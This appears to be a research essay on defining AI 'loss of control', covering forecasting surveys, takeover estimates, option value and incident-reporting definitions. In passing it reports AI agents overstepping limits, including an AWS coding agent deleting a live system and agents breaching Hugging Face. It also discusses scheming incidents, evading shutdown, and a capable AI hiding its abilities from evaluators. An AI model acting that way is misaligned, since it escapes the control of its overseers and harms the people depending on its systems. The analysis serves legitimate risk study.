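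Comparing medians can mislead here, as it can with the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises. But the report gives both figures for one sceptic, Blake, who put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 0.2 per cent and of the mass death at 1.5 per cent. That is an increase of about 7.5 times, close to the eightfold increase in the medians. Blake also assumed that the question about deaths would cover a terrorist using AI to design a virus, or a nuclear war caused by AI upsetting the balance of power. Neither requires loss of control of an AI system, so part of the eightfold increase may have nothing to do with recovery from loss of control.

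On the second question, the groups are closer as a ratio but further apart in percentage points. The concerned group's median falls from 167 to 32 times the sceptics', while the gap grows from about 20 to 31 percentage points. Blake thought the difference should not matter to governments, since even a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity was far too high.

In the institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 0.38 per cent chance that it would cause extinction by then. The median AI expert gave 12 and 3 per cent. The catastrophe estimate was therefore 5.6 times the extinction estimate for superforecasters and 4 times for experts. Here too, the two outcomes differ in severity as well as permanence.

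### The bad outcomes that sceptics expect

The last two rows of the table come from an extra survey that a participant suggested. Three of its six bad outcomes are extinction, caused deliberately by people using AI, deliberately by AI systems, or by accident. In a fourth, the population falls below half its 2023 level. In the other two, wellbeing is very low, either because people misuse AI or because AI lowers wellbeing without anyone intending it. Very low wellbeing means people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The median country in the years before the survey was Bolivia, at 5.7.

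The groups look surprisingly close over 1,000 years, at 30 and 40 per cent, but this comparison changes both the outcomes and the period. The figures for the same outcomes before 2100 separate the two effects. Widening the outcomes while keeping the deadline reduces the ratio between the groups from 167 to 4.6, and extending the deadline reduces it further to 1.3. The sceptics expect trouble later. They give 12 per cent to one of these outcomes occurring between 2100 and 2200 and 20 per cent to the following eight centuries, while the concerned group gives 3 and 1 per cent. (The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40 per cent, although their median for the whole period is 30. Medians of separate questions need not add up.)

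The groups also differ on which disasters are most likely. The sceptics' medians for the six outcomes by 2100 add up to about 7.6 per cent, of which the three forms of extinction account for only 0.06 percentage points. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5 per cent, and extinction accounts for 15.5 points, about two thirds. The sceptics consider very low wellbeing more likely than the concerned group does. They put its probability at 4 per cent through misuse and 2.5 per cent without human intent, compared with the concerned group's 2 and 1 per cent.

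People who seem unworried about existential catastrophe may therefore still expect serious harm that falls short of it. Sceptics suggested, for example, that AI might bring down civilisation through mass deaths, war or economic disaster, and that humanity would then recover and either control AI or do without it. The main question excludes this outcome, however many people die.

Not everything outside the main question is recoverable, though. The survey does not specify how long low wellbeing would have to last, so a surveillance state that made people miserable would count whether it lasted ten years or forever. The larger figures therefore combine temporary disasters with permanent ones that people survive, the kind that Greenblatt complained the institute's definition would miss.

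### When AI becomes the main power

None of these questions is about whether people would lose control of AI. Rosenberg and colleagues came closest when they asked by what year, if ever, AI would have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never", which suggests they thought the chance of it ever happening was below 50 per cent.

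The question does not explicitly require permanence, but its second sentence comes close. It requires AI by then to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other animals in 2023. No other species has an obvious way to take that power back from humans, so a forecaster who took the comparison seriously would probably imagine something very hard to reverse and would not count a year of AI rule that ended in a successful revolt.

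In another respect the question is much broader than loss of control, because it covers displacement whether or not people object. It could count a world in which people happily let trustworthy AI advisers make the important decisions, and some participants said that displacement need not be bad. The concerned group's answers suggest that many of its members were not thinking only of catastrophe. If they give displacement a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2045, but existential catastrophe only a 20 per cent chance by 2100, at least 30 percentage points must belong to futures in which AI displaces humans without causing extinction or collapse this century. This calculation again relies on comparing medians.

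Some of the sceptics also expected AI to take power. One wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would do so "of course", but that its values would be at least somewhat favourable to humans because of how people had trained it. Another, Flint, asked why anyone should assume that AI would kill people when it could subjugate them or cooperate with them on unequal terms. Both counted as sceptics in a study of extinction and collapse, but their remarks do not rule out permanent AI rule over living people.

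One concerned participant slightly lowered their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe after deciding that AI might well take over without immediately causing extinction. They tentatively put the chance of such a takeover at 10 per cent. Anyone who saw only the lower estimate might think the participant had become less worried about losing control.

### Whether early disasters raise the estimates

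The participants also said how their estimates would change if certain events happened by 2030, such as two separate incidents in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people. The median sceptic gave this a 0.2 per cent chance, but would have raised their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent if it happened.

When members of the concerned group spent about ten minutes on the question, they treated the incidents as one of the strongest signs of danger. But when they spent about an hour on it, their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe after such incidents was 17 per cent, down from an initial 25 per cent. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. They disagreed about whether a disaster that people survive makes a permanent one more likely, because it shows what AI can do, or less likely, because it frightens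 people into acting.

Sceptics and concerned participants also disagreed about whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. The sceptics' median forecast was 1 per cent and the concerned group's was 25 per cent. After such a finding, a sceptic with the alias Kim would have raised their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.02 to 5 per cent, for fear of an "AGI virus" that nobody could detect or hunt down. Ume, a concerned participant, would have lowered theirs from 60 to 3 per cent. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to pass the test would be foolish to reveal its abilities, so one that did was probably harmless.

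The participants' answers changed so much with an hour's thought that they should be read cautiously. Most evidence about forecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how quickly accuracy declines after that. With only 11 people in a group, a few changes of mind can move the median. The institute picked the participants because they disagreed, so neither group's median represents what experts in general believe.

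### What AI researchers say about permanent disempowerment

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran much larger but less in-depth surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which responds to critics of these surveys, the oldest question about catastrophe covers "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". Later surveys kept this question and added others about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

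The new phrase is broader than extinction. AI Impacts chose it to include scenarios that would effectively end humanity even if some people were still alive. But it is narrower than "extremely bad outcomes", which need not be permanent. It can therefore seem to relax a condition or add one, depending on which question it replaces.

The 2023 survey included 2,778 researchers. Nearly all answered the older question and one of three versions of the newer one, assigned at random.

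| What the question asked about in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction | 5 per cent |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5 per cent |
| The same, within 100 years | 5 per cent |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10 per cent |

Adding "permanent" did not change the median. Respondents may have assumed that anything extremely bad would last, especially since the older question gives extinction as its example. Or they may have answered both questions from the same general sense of how dangerous AI is. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 per cent even if many answers move slightly.

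The 10 per cent figure is harder to explain. Any permanent disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so nobody could consistently give the narrower question a higher probability. But each person saw only one version, so no individual had to be inconsistent. Chance could explain the difference, but one of the questions also had a median of 10 per cent in 2022, and hundreds of people answered each version in 2023. A more likely explanation is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. People often judge a specific story more probable than a general one that includes it. Round numbers may have exaggerated the effect. If slightly more than half of the answers are 5 per cent or lower, and the next common answer is 10, a few higher answers can move the median from 5 to 10.

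The question about control asks for the combined probability that people cannot control AI and that this leads to extinction or something similar. Respondents never gave a separate probability for being unable to control AI, so their answers, like Carlsmith's later totals, do not show how likely they thought recovery was.

### Critics of the wording

The phrase combines death with disempowerment, which AI Impacts accepts is a weakness. The surveys do not show how much of the 5 per cent is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and AI Impacts thinks the share for extinction may be low. Calling the result a 5 per cent "risk of extinction" could therefore mislead, particularly if "extinction" makes people think of different causes than "disempowerment" would. AI Impacts adds that the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes. It does matter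 for questions about recovery, because people might regain control after disempowerment but not after extinction.

"Similarly" is vague as well. Extinction is permanent, so a strict respondent might exclude AI rule that lasted 10,000 years, while another might include any loss of power that would outlive everyone now alive. The surveys set no threshold. This makes the question easier to answer than the one about a million years of collapse, but readers can't be sure what respondents meant.

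Some critics object to asking for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, which hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, but replies that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the answers at least disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

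Another objection is that people who write "5 per cent" may mean something far smaller. In one experiment, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results, because someone who wanted to express a tiny chance as a whole percentage would naturally write 0 or 1, and many respondents wrote numbers well above 5. It knows of only one study that has found the effect.

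Worried people might also have been more willing to take part, but the invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else.

O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked 4,260 AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3.4 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk, 4 per cent alignment and control, and 1 per cent disempowerment. Deliberate malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 per cent. These results are compatible with those of AI Impacts, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

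Passive loss of control gets more attention in these answers than the category names suggest. Overuse of AI accounts for 3.3 per cent, uncritical use for 3, loss of skills for 2.3, and lack of human oversight for 1.9. With disempowerment, these add up to 11.5 per cent, although this total may count some answers more than once because the researchers could put an answer in up to three categories. None of the categories separates reversible losses from permanent ones. The definition of existential risk covers "catastrophic or irreversible harm", so an answer could fit it without describing permanent harm. The answers date from the summer of 2024, two years before the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public.

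### When "irreversible" makes a category larger

Estimates by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, seem to show that a permanence condition can raise a probability estimate. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post, charts the figures he gave in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, with 15 per cent for systems that humans build and 7 per cent for smarter systems that those systems build. But he gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI.

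The larger figure has three parts:

22 (takeover) + 9 (extinction from other causes, such as war) + 15 (other ways) = 46

The other ways include humanity driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments during very fast technological change. The category is larger because it doesn't require AI to take over, and the word "irreversibly" does nothing to enlarge it. If Christiano had considered only *irreversible* takeovers, his estimate could not have been higher than 22 per cent.

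Christiano includes all 22 percentage points for takeover in his total for irreversible outcomes, so he seems to treat every takeover as permanent, or nearly so. For him, adding a permanence condition to "AI takeover" would change almost nothing. The sceptics in the 2023 study would presumably disagree, at least about some takeovers. However, Christiano gives different numbers on different days, so the exact match is only weak evidence of his view.

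His figures also show why surveys need to ask about permanence and death separately. He put the chance of an AI takeover that kills most people within ten years of powerful AI at 11 per cent, half of his total for takeover. In the other half, most people would still be alive then, but he counted their future as irreversibly damaged. Questions only about extinction and collapse could miss much of what he feared.

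The charts divide the future into "good" and "irreversibly messed up", and a commenter on the post objected that some futures are neither. If one person used AI to become an immortal dictator, whether the dictatorship ever ended might depend on that person's psychology. A thousand years of tyranny followed by a free and happy future would not be good in the sense that people should hurry towards it, but it would not be irreversible either. The same objection applies to any terrible loss of control that people eventually reverse. When a survey or chart has only a permanent category and a good one, readers may assume that the good category includes recoverable disasters.

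None of the studies described here varies the permanence condition alone. A survey could do so fairly easily by asking randomly assigned groups different questions. One group would estimate the chance that AI systems will take power from every human government by 2100 and hold it for at least a year. Another would estimate the chance that they will take power by then and humans will never regain it. A third would consider a loss lasting at least a century, which would help show what people mean by "never". All three versions would need the same test of who holds power, perhaps Greenblatt's question of whether the AI systems could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. AI Impacts already assigns different versions of its questions at random, so it could add these to a future survey without changing its method.

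## Arguments for and against making permanence a condition

Whether a law or a survey should include a permanence condition depends partly on what people lose, beyond the direct damage, when a loss of control becomes permanent. Environmental economists worked out an answer to a similar question in the 1970s.

### Losing the chance to choose again

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how much the land is worth wild. If people wait, they may learn its worth before deciding, whereas if they build at once, they may learn it too late to use the information. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision "quasi-option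 value", often shortened to option value. This value exists only if people are uncertain, cannot undo the decision and can learn something by waiting.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to hand its power grid to an AI system and scrap the manual controls. The handover saves $10 billion in the first period. In the second, it saves another $100 billion if the system is reliable and costs $80 billion if it isn't, with equal chances of each. By then, experience in other countries will have shown whether it is. These numbers are made up.

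| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over now, with no way back | 10 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 | $20 billion |
| Never hand over | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, and hand over only if the system is reliable | 0.5 × 100 | $50 billion |
| Hand over now, with a free way back | 10 + 0.5 × 100 | $60 billion |

An official who compared only the first two rows would hand over the grid, but waiting is worth $30 billion more, which is the option value. Comparing the last row with the first shows the cost of permanence. The AI system and its chance of failure are the same in both, but the handover is worth $40 billion less if nobody can undo it.

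The argument for a permanence condition has three premises: a permanent loss of control takes away people's ability to correct their mistakes, losing that ability is a harm beyond the direct damage, and permanent and temporary losses differ so much that they need separate treatment. The first two seem right, since people could not revise any decision that AI systems made after taking power permanently. But the third only justifies a separate category, which could be called "permanent loss of control". It doesn't show that "loss of control" should exclude temporary losses.

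The arithmetic does not support a sharp line between reversible and permanent handovers either. If going back costs *c* billion dollars, the handover is worth 60 − *c*/2 billion, for any *c* up to 80. Each extra billion in cost lowers the value by half a billion, and the value does not drop suddenly when recovery becomes impossible.

The case for waiting also depends on how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's argument assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. But people may be able to learn how an AI system runs a grid only by letting it run one. The government would then learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would be worth $10 billion, less than handing over the grid at once. A trial that people could end would be much better than either. Option value is therefore also a reason to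 study recoverable losses, since people can learn from them what goes wrong while they can still act on it.

### Keeping the alarm meaningful

Apollo Research worries about "crying wolf", meaning that people will stop listening if they keep hearing "loss of control" applied to small events. By the summer of 2026 this was already a practical problem. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience with UK government funding, counts cases with clear evidence suggesting scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what developers or users want) or related behaviour. Eastern Eye reported that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, and that some were relatively minor rule-breaking. An AI-generated OECD summary in an incident database was headlined *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety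 Concerns* (2026). Readers who learn that a "loss of control" was an assistant ignoring an instruction may well pay less attention to the next report.

The argument assumes that a broad definition produces many alarms without disasters, and that such alarms make people less responsive. The first assumption is true and the second is plausible, but a narrow definition could make people complacent too. Stix and colleagues also fear that the public will dismiss loss of control as a "remote, impalpable, and speculative threat". A definition that excludes everything that has happened so far could easily give that impression.

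Even if both assumptions hold, a severity threshold would solve the problem without a permanence condition. Apollo Research's category of Bounded loss excludes a deleted database but includes a disaster that costs billions of dollars before people stop it. Stix and colleagues also suggest that some small, contained events may be "canaries in the coal mine" for much worse ones, so someone would still have to watch for them whether or not they counted as loss of control.

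### Planning for the worst

Gruetzemacher prefers the 2026 Report's definition for emergency planning because it covers only catastrophic and existential risks. Shutting down power or communications could do enormous harm, so officials preparing such measures need a narrow class of events to plan for. He adds that events this extreme may often be easier to detect and verify than milder ones.

Planners can also start from a broader definition. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use one that requires potentially catastrophic consequences but not permanence. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. An event that is easy to recognise because it is already catastrophic may therefore be too advanced to stop.

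They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A permanence condition would not provide one, because officials have to act before they know whether recovery will be cheap, ruinously expensive or impossible. Officials can, however, judge what might happen if nobody intervened. Similarly, a fire brigade responds to a kitchen fire because it could spread, and the response is justified even if the house survives.

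Gruetzemacher's argument is much stronger for the most drastic measures. He would reserve a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure for cases such as imminent human disempowerment, and would require extremely high confidence that the threat was real, though he admits that officials may not be able to reach that confidence quickly. A narrow class makes sense for that decision, but officials could still use a broad one to decide when to start investigating.

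### Applying the condition in time

The main practical objection to a permanence condition is that nobody can apply it when a response is needed, because it depends on what happens later. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) suggests that an effective emergency response may need information within hours or even minutes. Nobody could establish in that time that a loss of control would be permanent.

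One reply is that people often make useful forecasts about permanence. A doctor who calls an illness incurable may turn out to be wrong, but the patient still needs to know the prognosis. The comparison is limited because doctors have seen earlier cases of the same illness, while there are no earlier cases of a global AI takeover.

A better reply is that some uses of the term don't require anyone to recognise a permanent loss of control. A forecaster can estimate the chance of one by 2100 without deciding whether a particular event qualifies. So the objection seems decisive for incident reports but has little force against long-run risk assessment.

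### Brief disasters and the record of past events

A permanence condition also excludes a loss of control that kills five million people in a day before engineers end it with little difficulty. Its defenders can reply that words such as "catastrophe" already cover this event, and that calling it something else doesn't make it less serious. That is true in conversation, but governments use definitions to assign responsibilities. If one agency has to prepare for permanent losses of control and others for terrorism and foreign cyberattacks, perhaps no agency will have to prepare for a brief disaster that an AI system causes by itself. If legislators noticed this gap, they could close it with a separate clause.

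Another objection is that requiring permanence leaves people with no events from which to estimate the risk. People who still control the world can only have seen zero permanent takeovers, however great the danger was. Even without this bias, people could learn little from a short record. If the chance of a takeover were 26 per cent a year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through ten years without one (0.74¹⁰).

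Counting recoverable losses helps with this problem only if people also record how close each one came to being permanent. Suppose AI agents get past a first safeguard 20 times a year, a second safeguard misses one in ten of those, and tests suggest that the last resort would fail one time in 50. The expected number of permanent losses is 20 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. This estimate assumes that the last resort works as well in a real escape as in tests, but an AI system that can fool two safeguards may be unusually good at fooling a third. An official who recorded only permanent losses could not make the estimate at all, because the first two figures come from records of recoverable ones.

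The Observatory's data show why a broader record can be useful. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations posted on X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The last month had 4.9 times as many incidents as the first, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so greater public interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard them as precursors of more serious scheming. The method depends on users noticing the behaviour and posting about it, so it will miss behaviour that AI systems successfully hide.

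The best reply to this objection is that researchers can keep such data under any name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a permanence condition but still discusses tracking precursors, such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. The condition could leave gaps in the data mainly when companies have a duty to report only what counts as loss of control, because they may then not disclose anything else.

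### When a rescue changes the label

Suppose an AI system attacks two hospitals and locks the staff out of their computers. After six hours, an engineer at the first hospital guesses a password and shuts the system down there. The second hospital never regains access and has to replace all its computers. Under a strict permanence condition, only the second hospital lost control, although the staff of both were equally helpless for six hours. Doctors, by contrast, count a heart attack as one whether or not the patient survives.

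Defenders of the condition can reply that control depends on people as well as machines. Bollinger and colleagues similarly treat loss of control as a property of the whole system in which a model operates, which includes its human overseers. If the first hospital had a tested off switch within reach, perhaps its staff never lost control.

This is a good reason to consider what people were able to do during the event, but it doesn't justify using later luck to judge whether they had been in control. The Report's 2025 phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", fits the hospitals better than strict permanence does, because neither hospital's staff had a clear path until the engineer guessed the password.

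The label can also affect incentives. If a quick recovery means that a company never officially lost control, the company has a reason to recover quickly, which is good, but also to declare the matter closed before anyone has checked for hidden copies of the AI.

### Compromise definitions

Several definitions fall between strict permanence and counting every malfunction. The table shows which objections each one meets.

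| Definition | Usable during the event | Includes brief, deadly losses | Keeps recovered losses in the record | Keeps the label after a quick rescue | Excludes trivial events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict permanence | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Either extremely costly or impossible" to regain control | Partly | Only if ending them is very costly | Only ruinous ones | No | Yes |
| Fixed duration, such as 24 hours | Only once the time is up | No | Only long ones | No | Not if they last |
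| Graded degrees | Yes, with provisional grades | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps at a lower grade | Only if the lowest grade has another name |
| State of control, with duration and severity reported separately | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a minimum threshold |

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* uses the phrase "either extremely costly or impossible", which requires a threshold for "extremely costly". A threshold of 1 per cent of a year's national output would be $300 billion for an economy of $30 trillion but only $200 million for one of $20 billion. A recovery that cost $1 billion would therefore be extremely costly in the smaller country but not in the larger one. This may be reasonable, since the smaller country would suffer more, but it complicates a definition meant for international use. The full cost is also not known until long after the event. Officials could instead use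 the expected cost of the best recovery plan they had at the time. They could then apply the label during the event, and would not have to withdraw it if a lucky guess later made recovery cheaper.

A fixed duration is harder to measure than it looks, because a rule must specify what it times and when the timing starts. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system. The service was down for 13 hours, which would seem to meet a 12-hour threshold but not a 24-hour one. However, the agent itself may have been out of control for only a few minutes. A gradual loss of control may also have no definite starting time. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when it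 began.

Graded schemes avoid a single cut-off. The scale by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues includes a Level 0 for normal operation, when nobody has seen signs of loss of control in research, testing or real use. Bollinger and colleagues use a graded view because they want detection methods that work across the whole range, from a chatbot that gets round a safety rule to a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown. The weakness of grades is that people leave them out. A newspaper headline can turn "a mild Deviation" into "loss of control", and the worry about false alarms then returns. Officials would also be unable to confirm the highest grade if it required permanence.

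The last definition in the table comes from Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025). In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, they apply a safety engineering method that separates hazards from losses. A loss is an outcome people want to prevent, such as deaths or economic collapse, and a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to one. The researchers note that most writers on AI would treat loss of control as a hazard, which may or may not result in harm. A minority view is that losing control of an AI system is a psychological harm in itself.

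An official using this approach might record that staff lost control of a grid at 09:10 and regained it at 15:40, that nobody died, and that regaining control cost $2 million. The official would leave the end time blank until staff regained control. If the loss were permanent, the end time would stay blank, so the official could record the loss without predicting whether it would be permanent.

The difficulty is deciding when control has been lost. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people could lose control long before advanced AI existed. A rule for officials would have to be much narrower. For example, it could define loss of control as the point when the people responsible for an AI system cannot direct or stop it in time to prevent serious harm. The words "in time" would cover cases where operators have a working off switch but don't know they need to use it.

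### Words, facts and values

Some of these disagreements disappear when people describe an event without using the term "loss of control." Suppose two officials argue over whether the Hugging Face breach was a loss of control. Both accept that OpenAI's agents broke into another company and that OpenAI later stopped them. If they also agree on how dangerous this was and what to do about it, they disagree only about the term. Investigating the breach further won't settle that disagreement, though it can still have consequences if a law uses the term.

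Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether frequent warnings make people less responsive and whether the causes of small losses also produce permanent ones. Experiments could help answer the first question. Evidence on the second is harder to get, though checking whether more capable systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones can provide some.

Officials can also agree on all the facts and disagree about values. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first removes a 50 per cent chance that an AI system will kill five million people in a day before engineers stop it, which saves 2.5 million lives on average. The second removes a 1 per cent chance of permanent AI rule under which everyone lives comfortably, and saves no lives. Someone who cares mainly about preventing deaths will choose the first, but someone who thinks it matters enormously that future generations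 govern themselves may choose the second. No definition can show which of them is right. But if the money is set aside for "loss of control" and the term has a permanence condition, only the second programme qualifies, and officials may fund it without discussing the choice.

### Matching the definition to the purpose

A definition based on the state of control, with no permanence condition, is best for incident reporting. A company could report a loss while it was still going on and add the duration, deaths and cost of recovery later. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments work with developers on a shared definition and consider making reports mandatory. The Observatory's definition suits research but is too broad for mandatory reporting. A chatbot that lies to its user shows a behaviour worth studying, but the user can usually end the conversation.

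Emergency planners need to know what an event could become. A sensible trigger for an emergency response would consider both how much harm the system could do if nobody intervened and how confident officials are that they can stop it. An escaped agent with access to a power grid might justify calling in a response team even if it had not yet done any harm. The 2026 Report's wording is more useful for the last step, when officials consider measures that would themselves do great harm. They would then be comparing the harm they expect from a shutdown with the danger that waiting would make recovery impossible.

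Long-run risk assessments should make permanence a condition, because the loss of all future choices is a large part of what makes an AI takeover so bad. The assessor should still define "permanent", for example as AI systems holding power over every government for at least 100 years. It would also help to report the probability of any such takeover, however brief, separately. Using the full phrase "permanent loss of control" would keep readers from comparing the result with a count of incidents.

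If a government can have only one definition for all these purposes, a broad one would probably do less damage. Officials can pick out the ruinous or permanent cases from a full record, but they can't recover the details of events that nobody had to report.
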